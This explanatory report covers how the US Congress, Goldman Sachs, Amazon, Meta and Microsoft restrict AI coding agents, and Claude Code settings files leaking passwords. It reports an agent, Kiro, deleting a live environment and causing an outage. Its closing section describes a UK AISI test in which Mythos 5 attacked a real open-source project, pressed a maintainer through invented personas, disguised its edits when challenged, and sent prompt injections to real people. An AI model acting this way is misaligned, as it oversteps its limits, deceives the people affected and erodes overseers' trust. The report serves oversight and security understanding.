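| Known approvals | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude |
| Data | Official data, without personal or physical-security details | Generally non-sensitive information |
| Claude Code | Not approved | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the House's conditional approval, as Roll Call describes it, covers "Claude Pro", a subscription in which Anthropic has included Claude Code. A House staffer with an approved subscription might therefore be able to install Claude Code without anyone at the House having assessed it as an agent. The rules on sensitive data would still apply, but an agent on a work laptop could read such data without anyone typing it in.

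Spending records don't show whether this has happened, because they name the vendor but not how staff used the subscription. POPVOX found that House offices spent about $71,000 on identifiable AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. Payments for Claude came to about $13,400 over the fifteen months POPVOX examined.

### The security case for keeping agents out

A congressional office is an unusually good target for prompt injection because much of its work is reading messages from strangers. Staff already use AI to sort constituent mail. An agent that did this with access to the whole inbox would meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. An attacker could email it instructions to forward the office's recent casework, which often includes medical, immigration or financial details.

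The same email can spoil an answer from a chatbot that sees only what a person pastes in, but the staffer would still have to do the forwarding. This protection is weaker when staff don't read what they copy. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's output into the public summary of an amendment to the defense bill, including a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". The mistake was embarrassing but didn't damage the office's files, whereas an agent with the aide's credentials could have made one that was much harder to reverse.

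The Senate also gives up relatively little by keeping coding agents away from most of its staff, who mainly write, research and answer constituents. Senate programmers lose more, but an exception for them would require separate environments and access tokens with limited permissions.

The larger weakness of the rules is enforcement. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, and nobody it asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining someone for breaking its AI rules. Most staffers said they didn't know the rules. One Republican aide had put all his phone contacts and years of text messages into a personal Claude account, which built and updated a database of reporters. Rules that rely on staff to report themselves will not stop this. Blocking unapproved programs on work computers would help, but it would not protect data that an aide has moved to a private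 account.

### Whether lawmakers can judge tools they may not use

Congress is considering laws on AI agents while many of its staff have never used one for official work. Wilson argues in her 2026 testimony that Congress cannot write AI law and oversee federal agencies' use of AI "from a position of institutional dependency". A person familiar with House operations similarly told the Washington Post that Congress can't oversee the executive branch effectively if its own working methods fall behind.

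The argument has some force for coding agents in particular. A staffer who has watched an agent fail, try another command and then find a forgotten password will understand credential scope better than one who has read a briefing. Without that experience, staff depend more on vendors and agencies to tell them what a safeguard can do. But lawmakers also regulate medicines and aircraft without hands-on experience, and they can call on outside experts and the Government Accountability Office, which has an innovation lab.

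Senate staff can also learn how an agent works without giving it Senate data. Roll Call describes how Zachary Florman, a House communications director who says he can't code, used his own Gemini subscription to build a program that monitors House websites and summarizes upcoming bills. He worked in his free time with public information. A Senate office could learn a lot from a similar exercise on a separate laptop with no Senate login.

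In *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Wilson, 2025), Wilson asks for "innovation sandboxes" where House offices can test tools before the whole institution adopts them. In her 2026 testimony, she proposes a $650,000 fund for eight agencies that support Congress, each of which would compare at least two AI products. She also wants $500,000 for faster security reviews in the House, where she says it is not uncommon for authorisation to take more than a year. POPVOX Foundation has a stake in faster reviews because a chatbot it built for new staff had waited from February to December 2025 without a decision. Under Wilson's plan, tools that need sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a full review, and these would almost certainly include a coding agent on an ordinary staff computer.

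The objection is therefore stronger against a bar that covers test machines than against one that covers computers holding Senate data. The Senate's secrecy makes it hard to tell which kind of bar it has. Both chambers were reviewing more tools in August, and because neither publishes a list, they could approve a coding agent without the public knowing.

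## Goldman Sachs: coding agents limited to engineers

Goldman Sachs lets its engineers use coding agents but has withdrawn the tools from most of its traders and bankers. The rule is in internal guidance that the bank updated in October 2026 and Bloomberg described on 2 November. Unlike the Senate, Goldman employs thousands of programmers, and its other staff had been using the agents for months before losing access.

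### Who lost access and who kept it

The guidance restricts Anthropic's Claude Code and "Microsoft's GitHub", according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's report. The restriction presumably applies to GitHub's AI coding tools, not its code hosting. It may not cover all of those tools, since a bank worried only about agents could have left Copilot's code suggestions available.

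About 12,000 engineers, roughly a quarter of Goldman's 47,000 employees, keep their access. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that "strats" keep it too. Strats are specialists who combine trading, quantitative research and software engineering.

Traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows, model market moves and positions, and produce text and graphics. Another source told Bloomberg that some traders are frustrated by the change. They can still use the GS AI Assistant, an in-house tool launched firmwide in June 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as a way to chat with language models "firewalled within Goldman" for tasks such as summarizing documents and helping with code.

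Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Goldman Sachs* that the affected teams have no internal replacement and are working more slowly again. This could be true even if they kept the assistant, as long as it only answers in text and traders have to run its scripts themselves.

### From praise in July to a limit in October

In July, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, praised "vibe coding" by non-technical staff. The term means describing a program to an AI system and letting it write the code. Argenti told Bloomberg that traders and bankers had built tools this way and passed them to engineers to improve. This let the people who best understood a problem make a first version without waiting for an engineer.

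The weak point of this arrangement is that a prototype can be useful before anyone has checked it. Once a trader's script seems to track client orders correctly, the trader has little reason to stop using it while an engineer rebuilds it. State of AI notes that engineers' code normally has to pass reviews and tests before it can affect important systems. A script that a trader runs alone may not go through these checks.

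Goldman's spokesman, Nick Carcaterra, described the earlier access as a trial. He said Goldman gives employees some AI tools "to determine the best use cases". According to ifeng Tech's *高盛收紧Claude Code等AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), he added that Goldman weighs productivity, risk management and other factors before deciding who should have a tool long term. On this account, Argenti was praising an experiment that the bank later ended. None of the reports includes its results, such as how many prototypes the engineers adopted or whether any caused a problem.

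### Possible reasons behind the stated one

The explanation, "productivity and risk management", could justify almost any decision about software, and Cornelißen calls it thin. Goldman has not reported an incident or named a specific risk, so any more detailed explanation is an inference.

Concern about unreviewed code fits the known facts best. It explains why strats kept their access, since writing software is already part of their job. It is also consistent with how Goldman runs the agents it has built with Anthropic's help for trade accounting and client onboarding. Those agents use Claude too, but engineering teams run them.

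**Information barriers** may have played a part. A bank that advises on a takeover has to keep that knowledge from its own traders, who could profit from it. An agent running under a trader's account can't open a folder that is closed to the trader, but it can search thousands of files left open by mistake, which a person would rarely do. This is probably not the main reason, because strats work closely with traders and an agent could find the same files through their accounts.

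**Cost** may also be a reason, since agents call the model often. But engineers probably account for most of that spending, and they kept the tools, so taking agents away from traders would save little unless many traders were using them heavily.

Vendor risk is an unlikely explanation for the guidance. It restricts products from two companies, and Goldman was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's stock-market listing at the time. Goldman's in-house assistant still uses Anthropic's models, among others.

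The remaining possible reason for the restriction is that untrained users might mishandle credentials. There is more public evidence to test this inference than any of the others.

### Passwords in Claude Code's settings files

In early November, the software security company Apiiro published a study of passwords and keys that Claude Code users had exposed on GitHub. The study shows how an agent can leak credentials in ordinary use, though it came out after Goldman had updated its guidance and so could not have prompted the change.

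The leak begins when Claude Code asks to run a command and the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the program saves these approvals in a file called settings.local.json inside the project folder. The saved rule may be a general pattern, such as any command that starts the project's tests, or it may be the exact command. If a developer approves a database login command that contains the password, Claude Code may save the password too, in plain text.

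To try to keep the file from leaving the computer, Claude Code adds it to the user's personal list of files for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to ignore. It does this the first time it writes the file in a project that uses Git. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the list applies only on that computer, so it isn't copied to a colleague's machine with the project, and that it has no effect on a file Git is already tracking.

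According to *SecBlog Weekly 011* (Reed, 2026), Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November. It counted values as secrets if they matched a known key format or were passwords or tokens next to a public server's address. An AI reviewer also had to agree that each value was a secret.

| Where Apiiro looked | Files found | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 104,185 | 1,379 different secrets in 1,122 files (1.1%) |
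| Older versions of that file | Not reported | 734 more, in 509 repositories |
| Settings files that teams share on purpose | 76,011 | At least one in 298 files (0.4%) |
| All of these, plus saved agent transcripts | Not reported | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets open a database directly. Apiiro also found 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud service. Sixty-three organisations, mostly software companies, own some of the files. One file held the owner password for a database of medical records, and another held a database vendor's own administrator key.

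In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Deleting it isn't enough, because Git keeps old versions and other users may have copied the repository. Apiiro therefore advises owners to replace every credential the file has ever held before they clean up.

### The limits of the finding

The 1.1% is a share of published settings files and is weak evidence of how many Claude Code users have leaked a password. Most users may never publish the file, and Apiiro could not see private repositories, where a bank would normally keep its code. Apiiro did not try any of the credentials. One company it notified confirmed that its key had been live, but many of the others may have expired or belonged to test systems. Apiiro did not report whether anyone has misused them.

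A smaller study by the security vendor Lakera looked for the same file in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. Lakera found live credentials in 33 of those files, about one in 13. That rate is seven times Apiiro's, but it comes from a few hundred files that were published in a different way. The two studies agree on how the leak happens, but how often it happens remains uncertain.

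Apiiro also found that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a change to the settings file listed Claude as a co-author. Apiiro infers that Claude itself often adds the file to the project's history. This is plausible, but the co-author line shows only that Claude took part in the change. The user may have asked it to include every file in the folder.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found secrets in 3.2% of the code changes made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub. It warns against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and publish. People who use Claude Code may also work on different projects, such as new ones that connect to many outside services.

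Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 7 November that his team was working on prevention and that nobody should put the settings file under version control. He recommended scanning for secrets and said Anthropic was considering building a scanner into Claude Code. Users had reported parts of the problem as early as August 2025, but the reports were closed after 60 days without activity, according to IT之家's *官方正在修复：Claude Code被爆把密码写进项目文件，GitHub上发现2539个真实凭据* (2026).

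### Whether a limit to engineers would prevent such leaks

These studies support restricting how agents handle credentials, but not restricting agents to engineers. People who publish code on GitHub are mostly programmers, and most of the organisations Apiiro identified are software companies. Neither Apiiro nor Lakera compared engineers with other users. A trader might be more careless than the average developer, or might have fewer passwords to expose.

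One of Apiiro's results suggests that engineers could be the greater risk. About one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The file grows each time a user grants a standing approval, so heavy users are the most likely to have saved a password. At Goldman, the heaviest users are probably engineers, whose credentials also tend to give the widest access.

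A saved password would do less harm in a bank's private repository than on public GitHub, but it could still let a colleague into a system they aren't authorized to use. Another agent working in the same project could also find and use it, as happened with the token at PocketOS.

For this risk, technical controls would do more than a rule about job titles. Goldman could scan every code change before it leaves a developer's machine, issue credentials that expire quickly, and have a separate program supply passwords to keep them out of commands. These controls would protect engineers too. Limiting agents to engineers does mean the bank has to enforce the controls on fewer machines, and engineers are more likely to recognise a password in a command before they approve it.

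Goldman could also have let traders keep building prototypes in a sandbox with invented client data and no live credentials. That would have preserved much of what Argenti praised in July, but it would have been less useful for monitoring real trading flows, one of the traders' main uses for the agents.

### Hong Kong and other banks

Goldman had already restricted Claude in April 2026 for a different reason, removing it from the internal AI platform for its bankers in Hong Kong while ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available. Reuters (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Goldman had consulted Anthropic, interpreted their contract strictly and concluded that employees in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic products. teiss notes that Anthropic does not list Hong Kong among the places where it officially offers Claude.

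| | Hong Kong, April | Guidance of October |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost access | Bankers in Hong Kong | Most traders and bankers |
| Products | Claude in any form | Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools |
| Reason | Contract with Anthropic | Productivity and risk management |
| Still available | ChatGPT and Gemini | The in-house assistant |

The April decision also removed Claude as a chatbot, so it was unrelated to agents' system access. If Goldman applies its reading of the contract to everyone in Hong Kong, engineers there can't use Claude Code either, even though the October guidance would allow it.

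According to State of AI, JPMorgan Chase took Claude off its approved list in Hong Kong in June. Its general rule on agents may be stricter than Goldman's. 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, says chief executive Jamie Dimon warned of "rogue agents" in October and said the bank does not allow outside AI agents internally. Taken literally, that would bar Claude Code even for engineers, but JPMorgan could still use Claude models as chatbots or inside agents it builds itself. The summary paraphrases Dimon's statement in only one sentence, so the exact rule may differ.

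The same article reports that Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to customer deposits and that Citigroup bars third-party agents from logging in to accounts or making trades. Those rules seem to concern agents that act for customers, so they aren't evidence of which tools the two banks give their own programmers.

Harrison (2026), in *Goldman’s shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, expects more institutions to take AI tools away from traders and bankers, and thinks they will have good reasons. Goldman's approach is easier to copy than the notices Chinese state banks received about OpenClaw, because a rule based on an employee's job doesn't need rewriting whenever a new agent comes out. But each bank would have to decide which jobs count as engineering, and Goldman's exception for strats shows that this distinction is already unclear on a trading floor.

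## Amazon and Meta: which agents engineers may use, and with what approval

Amazon and Meta both restricted their engineers' use of rivals' coding agents while building agents of their own. From late 2025 until May 2026, Amazon steered engineers to its in-house agent, Kiro, and required formal approval to use Claude Code for production work. It also tightened its review of changes to important systems after several outages, some of which involved its own AI tools. In June 2026, news broke that Meta had told engineers in one division to limit their use of Claude Code and Codex because it feared their output would end up in training data for Meta's own models.

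### Amazon steers its engineers to Kiro

Amazon released Kiro, its in-house AI coding tool, in July 2025. In November, it told engineers in a memo on its internal news site that "we do not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools", according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon would keep supporting the tools engineers already used. Reuters interpreted the memo as ruling out Codex and Claude Code and as a way to bolster Kiro.

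Business Insider's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees* reports that staff needed formal approval to use Claude Code for production work or live products. Presumably they could still try it on experiments.

Many engineers objected, and about 1,500 staff backed a call on an internal forum for Amazon to adopt Claude Code officially, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Some critics who help sell Bedrock, the Amazon service through which customers can get Claude Code, asked how they could credibly promote a tool they weren't allowed to use in their official work. Amazon pointed out that roughly 70% of its software engineers used Kiro. That figure is weak evidence of which tool they preferred, because the company had been pushing them toward Kiro.

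TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* presents the rule as an example of a large company trying to adopt AI quickly without losing control of security and compliance, but this explanation is weak because Kiro is also an agent, needs much the same access as Claude Code, and runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The rule did give Amazon control of the harness, so no outside vendor could change it in an update. Developers later found a hidden marker in Claude Code, which shows that this control has some value, but they found it only after Amazon had dropped the restriction.

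### The December outage

The first of the outages to become public involved Kiro. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro change the system behind Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published on 20 February 2026, attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter.

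None of the accounts gives Kiro's exact task. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests a repair job. The agent at PocketOS was also trying to fix a fault when it deleted the company's data.

According to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but nobody required it this time. Gizmodo links this to the engineer's permissions, which were broader than usual, and reports that Kiro's changes usually need approval from two people. If that is right, one badly configured role (a named set of permissions) both allowed the deletion and removed the approval requirement.

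Amazon says the event affected a single service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. The region was in mainland China. A much larger AWS outage in October 2025, which the newspaper did not link to AI tools, lasted 15 hours and took many customers' apps and websites, including ChatGPT, offline.

The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding tool. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later public rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The newspaper may therefore have named the wrong division, but Amazon did not deny that the incident happened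 or that an AI tool played a part in it.

### The retail outages of March 2026

On 2 March, shoppers on Amazon's marketplaces saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reports that the incident led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors. An internal review identified Amazon's AI coding tool, Q, as one of the primary contributors.

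Three days later, the website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases, check their accounts or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the failures. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one faulty change did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or to correct an overstated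 claim.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the 2 March incident, since the internal review had named Q.

Amazon's denial covers only outages over about a week, whereas the briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon has acknowledged three incidents in which someone was using an AI tool, including the December outage and the earlier Q incident.

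| Incident | AI tool and its role | Permissions | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-December 2025 | Amazon Q Developer; staff let it resolve an issue | The operator's | A system outside AWS, according to Amazon |
| Mid-December 2025 | Kiro; staff let it resolve an issue | The engineer's, broader than expected | Cost Explorer in one region, for 13 hours |
| 2 March 2026 | Q; probably gave the faulty advice | Not relevant if a person made the change | Delivery times, with nearly 120,000 lost orders |
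| 5 March 2026 | Apparently none | Not relevant | Checkout, accounts and prices, for nearly six hours |

### User error and agent error

Amazon said the engineer in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected", which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson added, in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, that users configure what Kiro can do and that by default it requests approval before taking any action.

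Much of this is right. Kiro could delete the environment only because the engineer's role allowed it, so least-privilege access would have prevented the outage whatever the agent tried to do.

"User error" describes only part of what caused the outage. The engineer was wrong to leave an agent alone with a dangerous permission, but Kiro was also wrong to use that permission on a running service. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose to make the deletion, and a better choice would also have prevented the outage.

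An engineer could have done the same thing, but engineers may hold an excessive permission for years without ever using it. An agent that tries one fix after another is more likely to use whatever its role allows. Goel's small test agent, for instance, sometimes used the shell for a job that needed only file access.

Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon has provided no data that would let outsiders check this. To settle the question, Amazon would have to compare how often agents and people cause incidents when they make similar changes with the same permissions.

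Even Amazon might struggle to make this comparison, because investigators who start from logs that attribute an agent's actions to the engineer will tend to find user error. If the agent had its own identity and role, investigators could see which actions it took and what someone had decided to allow it to do.

It is also unclear whether the engineer or the agent made the final decision to delete the environment. Kiro asks for approval by default, but the engineer may have turned these requests off. Amazon's internal postmortem presumably has the answer, but the company has not published it.

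Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user, and some employees who spoke to the newspaper were already skeptical of the company's push to use AI.

In the wiki incident, an engineer acted on the tool's advice. Limiting the tool's permissions or sandboxing it would not have helped, and a chatbot could have caused the same failure. "User error" fits this case better because the engineer could have checked the advice, though the tool was still wrong. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have, which is a design fault that neither the engineer nor the tool caused.

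### Which new controls Amazon confirmed

Amazon announced that AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems after the December outage. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify whether the review rule covers an agent's access. This gap is important because, if only people need the review, an agent can still inherit the access of an engineer who has already passed it.

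The most widely reported control at Amazon is a sign-off rule that the company denies having. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they do not need this sign-off. It also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

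Internal Amazon documents describe new approval rules, but only for particular systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a temporary reset covering roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers' orders and payments. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists two-person review of code changes, mandatory documentation and audits by executives.

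| Control | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access | AWS | Amazon confirmed it |
| Staff training | AWS | Amazon confirmed it |
| Updated internal guidance after the wiki incident | Retail | Amazon confirmed it |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Retail | Amazon denies it |
| 90-day reset with two-person review | About 335 retail systems | Reported from internal documents |

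The denial and the reset are compatible if the reset applies to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it. That would also be better than a rule for AI-assisted changes, which works only if engineers declare their use of AI and would miss a change that a person typed after reading bad AI advice. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, says that a requirement for two people to authorize code changes was in some cases absent or bypassed, so some of the earlier failures had nothing to do with a missing AI policy.

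Two-person review checks code changes before they go live, but an agent with live credentials can delete an environment without proposing a code change. The AWS rule on production access therefore addresses the December failure more directly. Review also slows work down, as Treadwell acknowledged when he called the temporary measures "controlled friction". For the longer term, he promised both "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed rules and checks by AI agents. The fixed rules are safer because a checking agent may make the same mistake as the agent it checks.

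### Amazon lifts the restriction

In May 2026, Amazon dropped its restriction on the two main rival agents, Claude Code and Codex. The Technology Express' *Amazon Expands Claude Code and Codex Access to Employees* quotes a note to staff from Jim Haughwout, a vice president responsible for Amazon's software-building tools. He wrote that Claude Code was already available throughout the company and that Codex would follow on 12 May. Both would run through Bedrock, and a spokesperson confirmed that staff no longer needed separate approvals. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* describes the decision as giving in to employees' demands.

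The access is for all corporate employees, not only engineers, which makes Amazon's policy far more open than Goldman's. Amazon announced it about two months into the 90-day reset, so the temporary rules on critical systems were probably still in force. Evidently the company did not think that blocking other vendors' agents would prevent outages. The AI tools in the known incidents were Amazon's own, which supports that view.

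Running the agents through Bedrock gives Amazon some of the control it had with Kiro. Requests to the models go to Amazon's own cloud, which reduces the risk that source code leaks to another company. But the agents are still other companies' programs, and they can use whatever credentials an employee gives them.

Amazon has also reconsidered how it measures AI use. In February, employees said the company wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Such a target can undermine safety rules because it rewards engineers for giving agents tasks that don't suit them. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's software engineers, calls measures such as tool adoption and token usage (the amount of text a model reads and writes) "deeply flawed". The memo asks teams to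 judge engineers by long-term outcomes instead. But it still urges engineers who haven't started using AI to do so as soon as possible, and expects the flawed measures to keep correlating with good results for some time.

### Meta and the risk of training on a rival's output

Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex address a different concern, that the company might distill a rival's model by accident. Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* reports on guidelines for engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division. One memo told some teams to pause tasks that used the outside tools, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (30 June 2026).

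The division is especially exposed to this because of its work. Meta is building its own coding agent, MetaCode, and wants to rely less on Claude. The State of AI reports that the division's engineers generate programming challenges that serve as reinforcement learning data. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem, an automatic test scores the attempt, and training makes successful behavior more likely.

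A rival's output can enter that process in several ways. An engineer might ask Claude Code to write a reference solution, and training MetaCode on it would be distillation in the ordinary sense. Or the engineer might have Claude Code write only the problem and its tests. MetaCode would then learn from its own attempts and absorb much less of Claude's ability, but Anthropic could still object that Meta had used Claude to build a competitor.

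Ordinary programming work can carry the same risk. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* describes a request that engineers across the company use MetaCode for at least one code change a week to help improve the models. An engineer who drafted such a change in Claude Code and pasted it into MetaCode could add a rival's output to the training data with nothing to identify its source.

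The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* reports that the memo warned of serious escalations with partner companies if their models' output leaked into the training data. Meta's contracts are not public, but AI companies' standard terms commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to train competing models. Anthropic had also just accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's capabilities, so Meta had good reason to expect a dispute if it was careless.

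The contract problem doesn't depend on what an agent can access. Suppose a Meta engineer runs Claude Code in a sealed container, with no credentials and no network access except to the model, and has it write 200 programming exercises for MetaCode. The agent can't delete or leak anything important, but the contract problem is the same as on an unrestricted laptop. A chatbot that wrote the same exercises would also cause it. An engineer who gives Claude Code broad credentials to repair a live server takes a serious security risk, but causes no distillation as long as Meta keeps the session and the resulting code out of its training data.

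Meta also needs a different remedy, which is to record which model produced each piece of training data and exclude what it may not use. The audit gap is different too, because code that an engineer copies by hand has no label showing which model wrote it. Pausing the work was a sensible precaution, because Meta can delete a suspect exercise before training, but once a model has learned from it, the company may have to retrain from an earlier version.

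The limits are therefore unlike Meta's reported ban on OpenClaw in February, which was about privacy and unpredictable behavior, and separate from the company's effort to cut spending. Earlier in June, a memo to about 6,000 employees announced a system to track AI use in real time, set budgets and limit token spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). Those budgets apply to engineers' AI use whether or not the output ends up in training data.

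### Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses

In May 2026, The Verge reported that Microsoft was also canceling most of its direct Claude Code licenses and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, its own command-line coding agent. Microsoft had adopted Claude Code only about six months earlier (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*), and thousands of its developers used it.

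Microsoft's official reason for pulling Claude Code licenses was to consolidate on one tool. But The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* cites sources who said that savings at the end of the fiscal year were a major reason. It adds that Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular inside the company. Forcing engineers to use Copilot CLI would give the GitHub team more feedback and more reason to catch up.

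Security can't explain much of the decision, because Copilot CLI also runs commands on the developer's machine, so the change does little to limit the damage an agent can do. Distrust of Anthropic's models doesn't explain it either, since engineers can still use them through Copilot CLI, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a digest of The Verge's report. The one hint of a security motive comes from Tokenfeed, a satirical site, which says the executive who announced the change mentioned working directly with GitHub on security requirements. Owning the tool would make that easier, which is a reason to control the product rather than a complaint about Claude Code.

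### Four motives

Companies rarely give their full reasons for restricting an agent, so it helps to ask what would have to change before they could lift the restriction.

| Motive | What would remove the need for the restriction | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Narrower credentials, or reliable checks before a change goes live | Amazon's review rules for critical systems |
| Contract | The vendor's permission, or proof that its output stays out of training data | Meta's limits in its applied AI division |
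| Cost | Lower prices or a larger budget | Meta's token budgets |
| Competition | An in-house agent that staff would choose anyway | Amazon's preference for Kiro |

Cost and competition could both explain Microsoft's decision, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The timing suggests cost, while the choice of replacement suggests competition, though Microsoft would also save money by using a coding agent it already owns.

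Meta's motives can overlap too. Replacing Claude Code with MetaCode would lower its bills, avoid the contract problem, and give it training data from its own engineers. But a wish to promote MetaCode doesn't alone explain why Meta paused particular tasks in the division that produces training data, or why it kept allowing new external models elsewhere.

The motive is least clear for Amazon's approval rule. The rule applied to production work, where an agent can do the most damage, and Amazon lifted it when it began running the rival agents through its own cloud. Both facts are consistent with a security motive, but Amazon was promoting Kiro for the same work, and the December outage showed that Kiro could do that kind of damage too. Alibaba also moved its staff to its own agent, but it could cite hidden code in Claude Code. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have cited a flaw in a rival's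 agent, and both continued to use Anthropic's models in their own agents.

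## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: limits on internet access after incidents

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had announced tighter rules in August, after a Claude model attacked a real software project during an AISI test. Both organisations were running the agents themselves, and both imposed the restrictions because of actions the agents took without an attacker's involvement.

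### The July test

AISI measures, among other things, how much advanced models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It has agents break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to retrieve a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 122 runs by seven models, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

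AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Both choices make sense for testing the most a model can do, since a real attacker would also have internet access. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. None of the agents tried to break out, and they had no need to because they could already reach the internet.

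In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine Mythos 5 runs were involved.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It used accounts for several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages, including prompt injections, meant to get real people or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

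UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect outside the test. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts failed because people were vigilant, not because a technical barrier stopped them.

The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had not been clear to the institute that models trained to respect such limits needed that instruction.

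### What the replays showed

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic investigated separately but shared findings, and published their results on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the institute's work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

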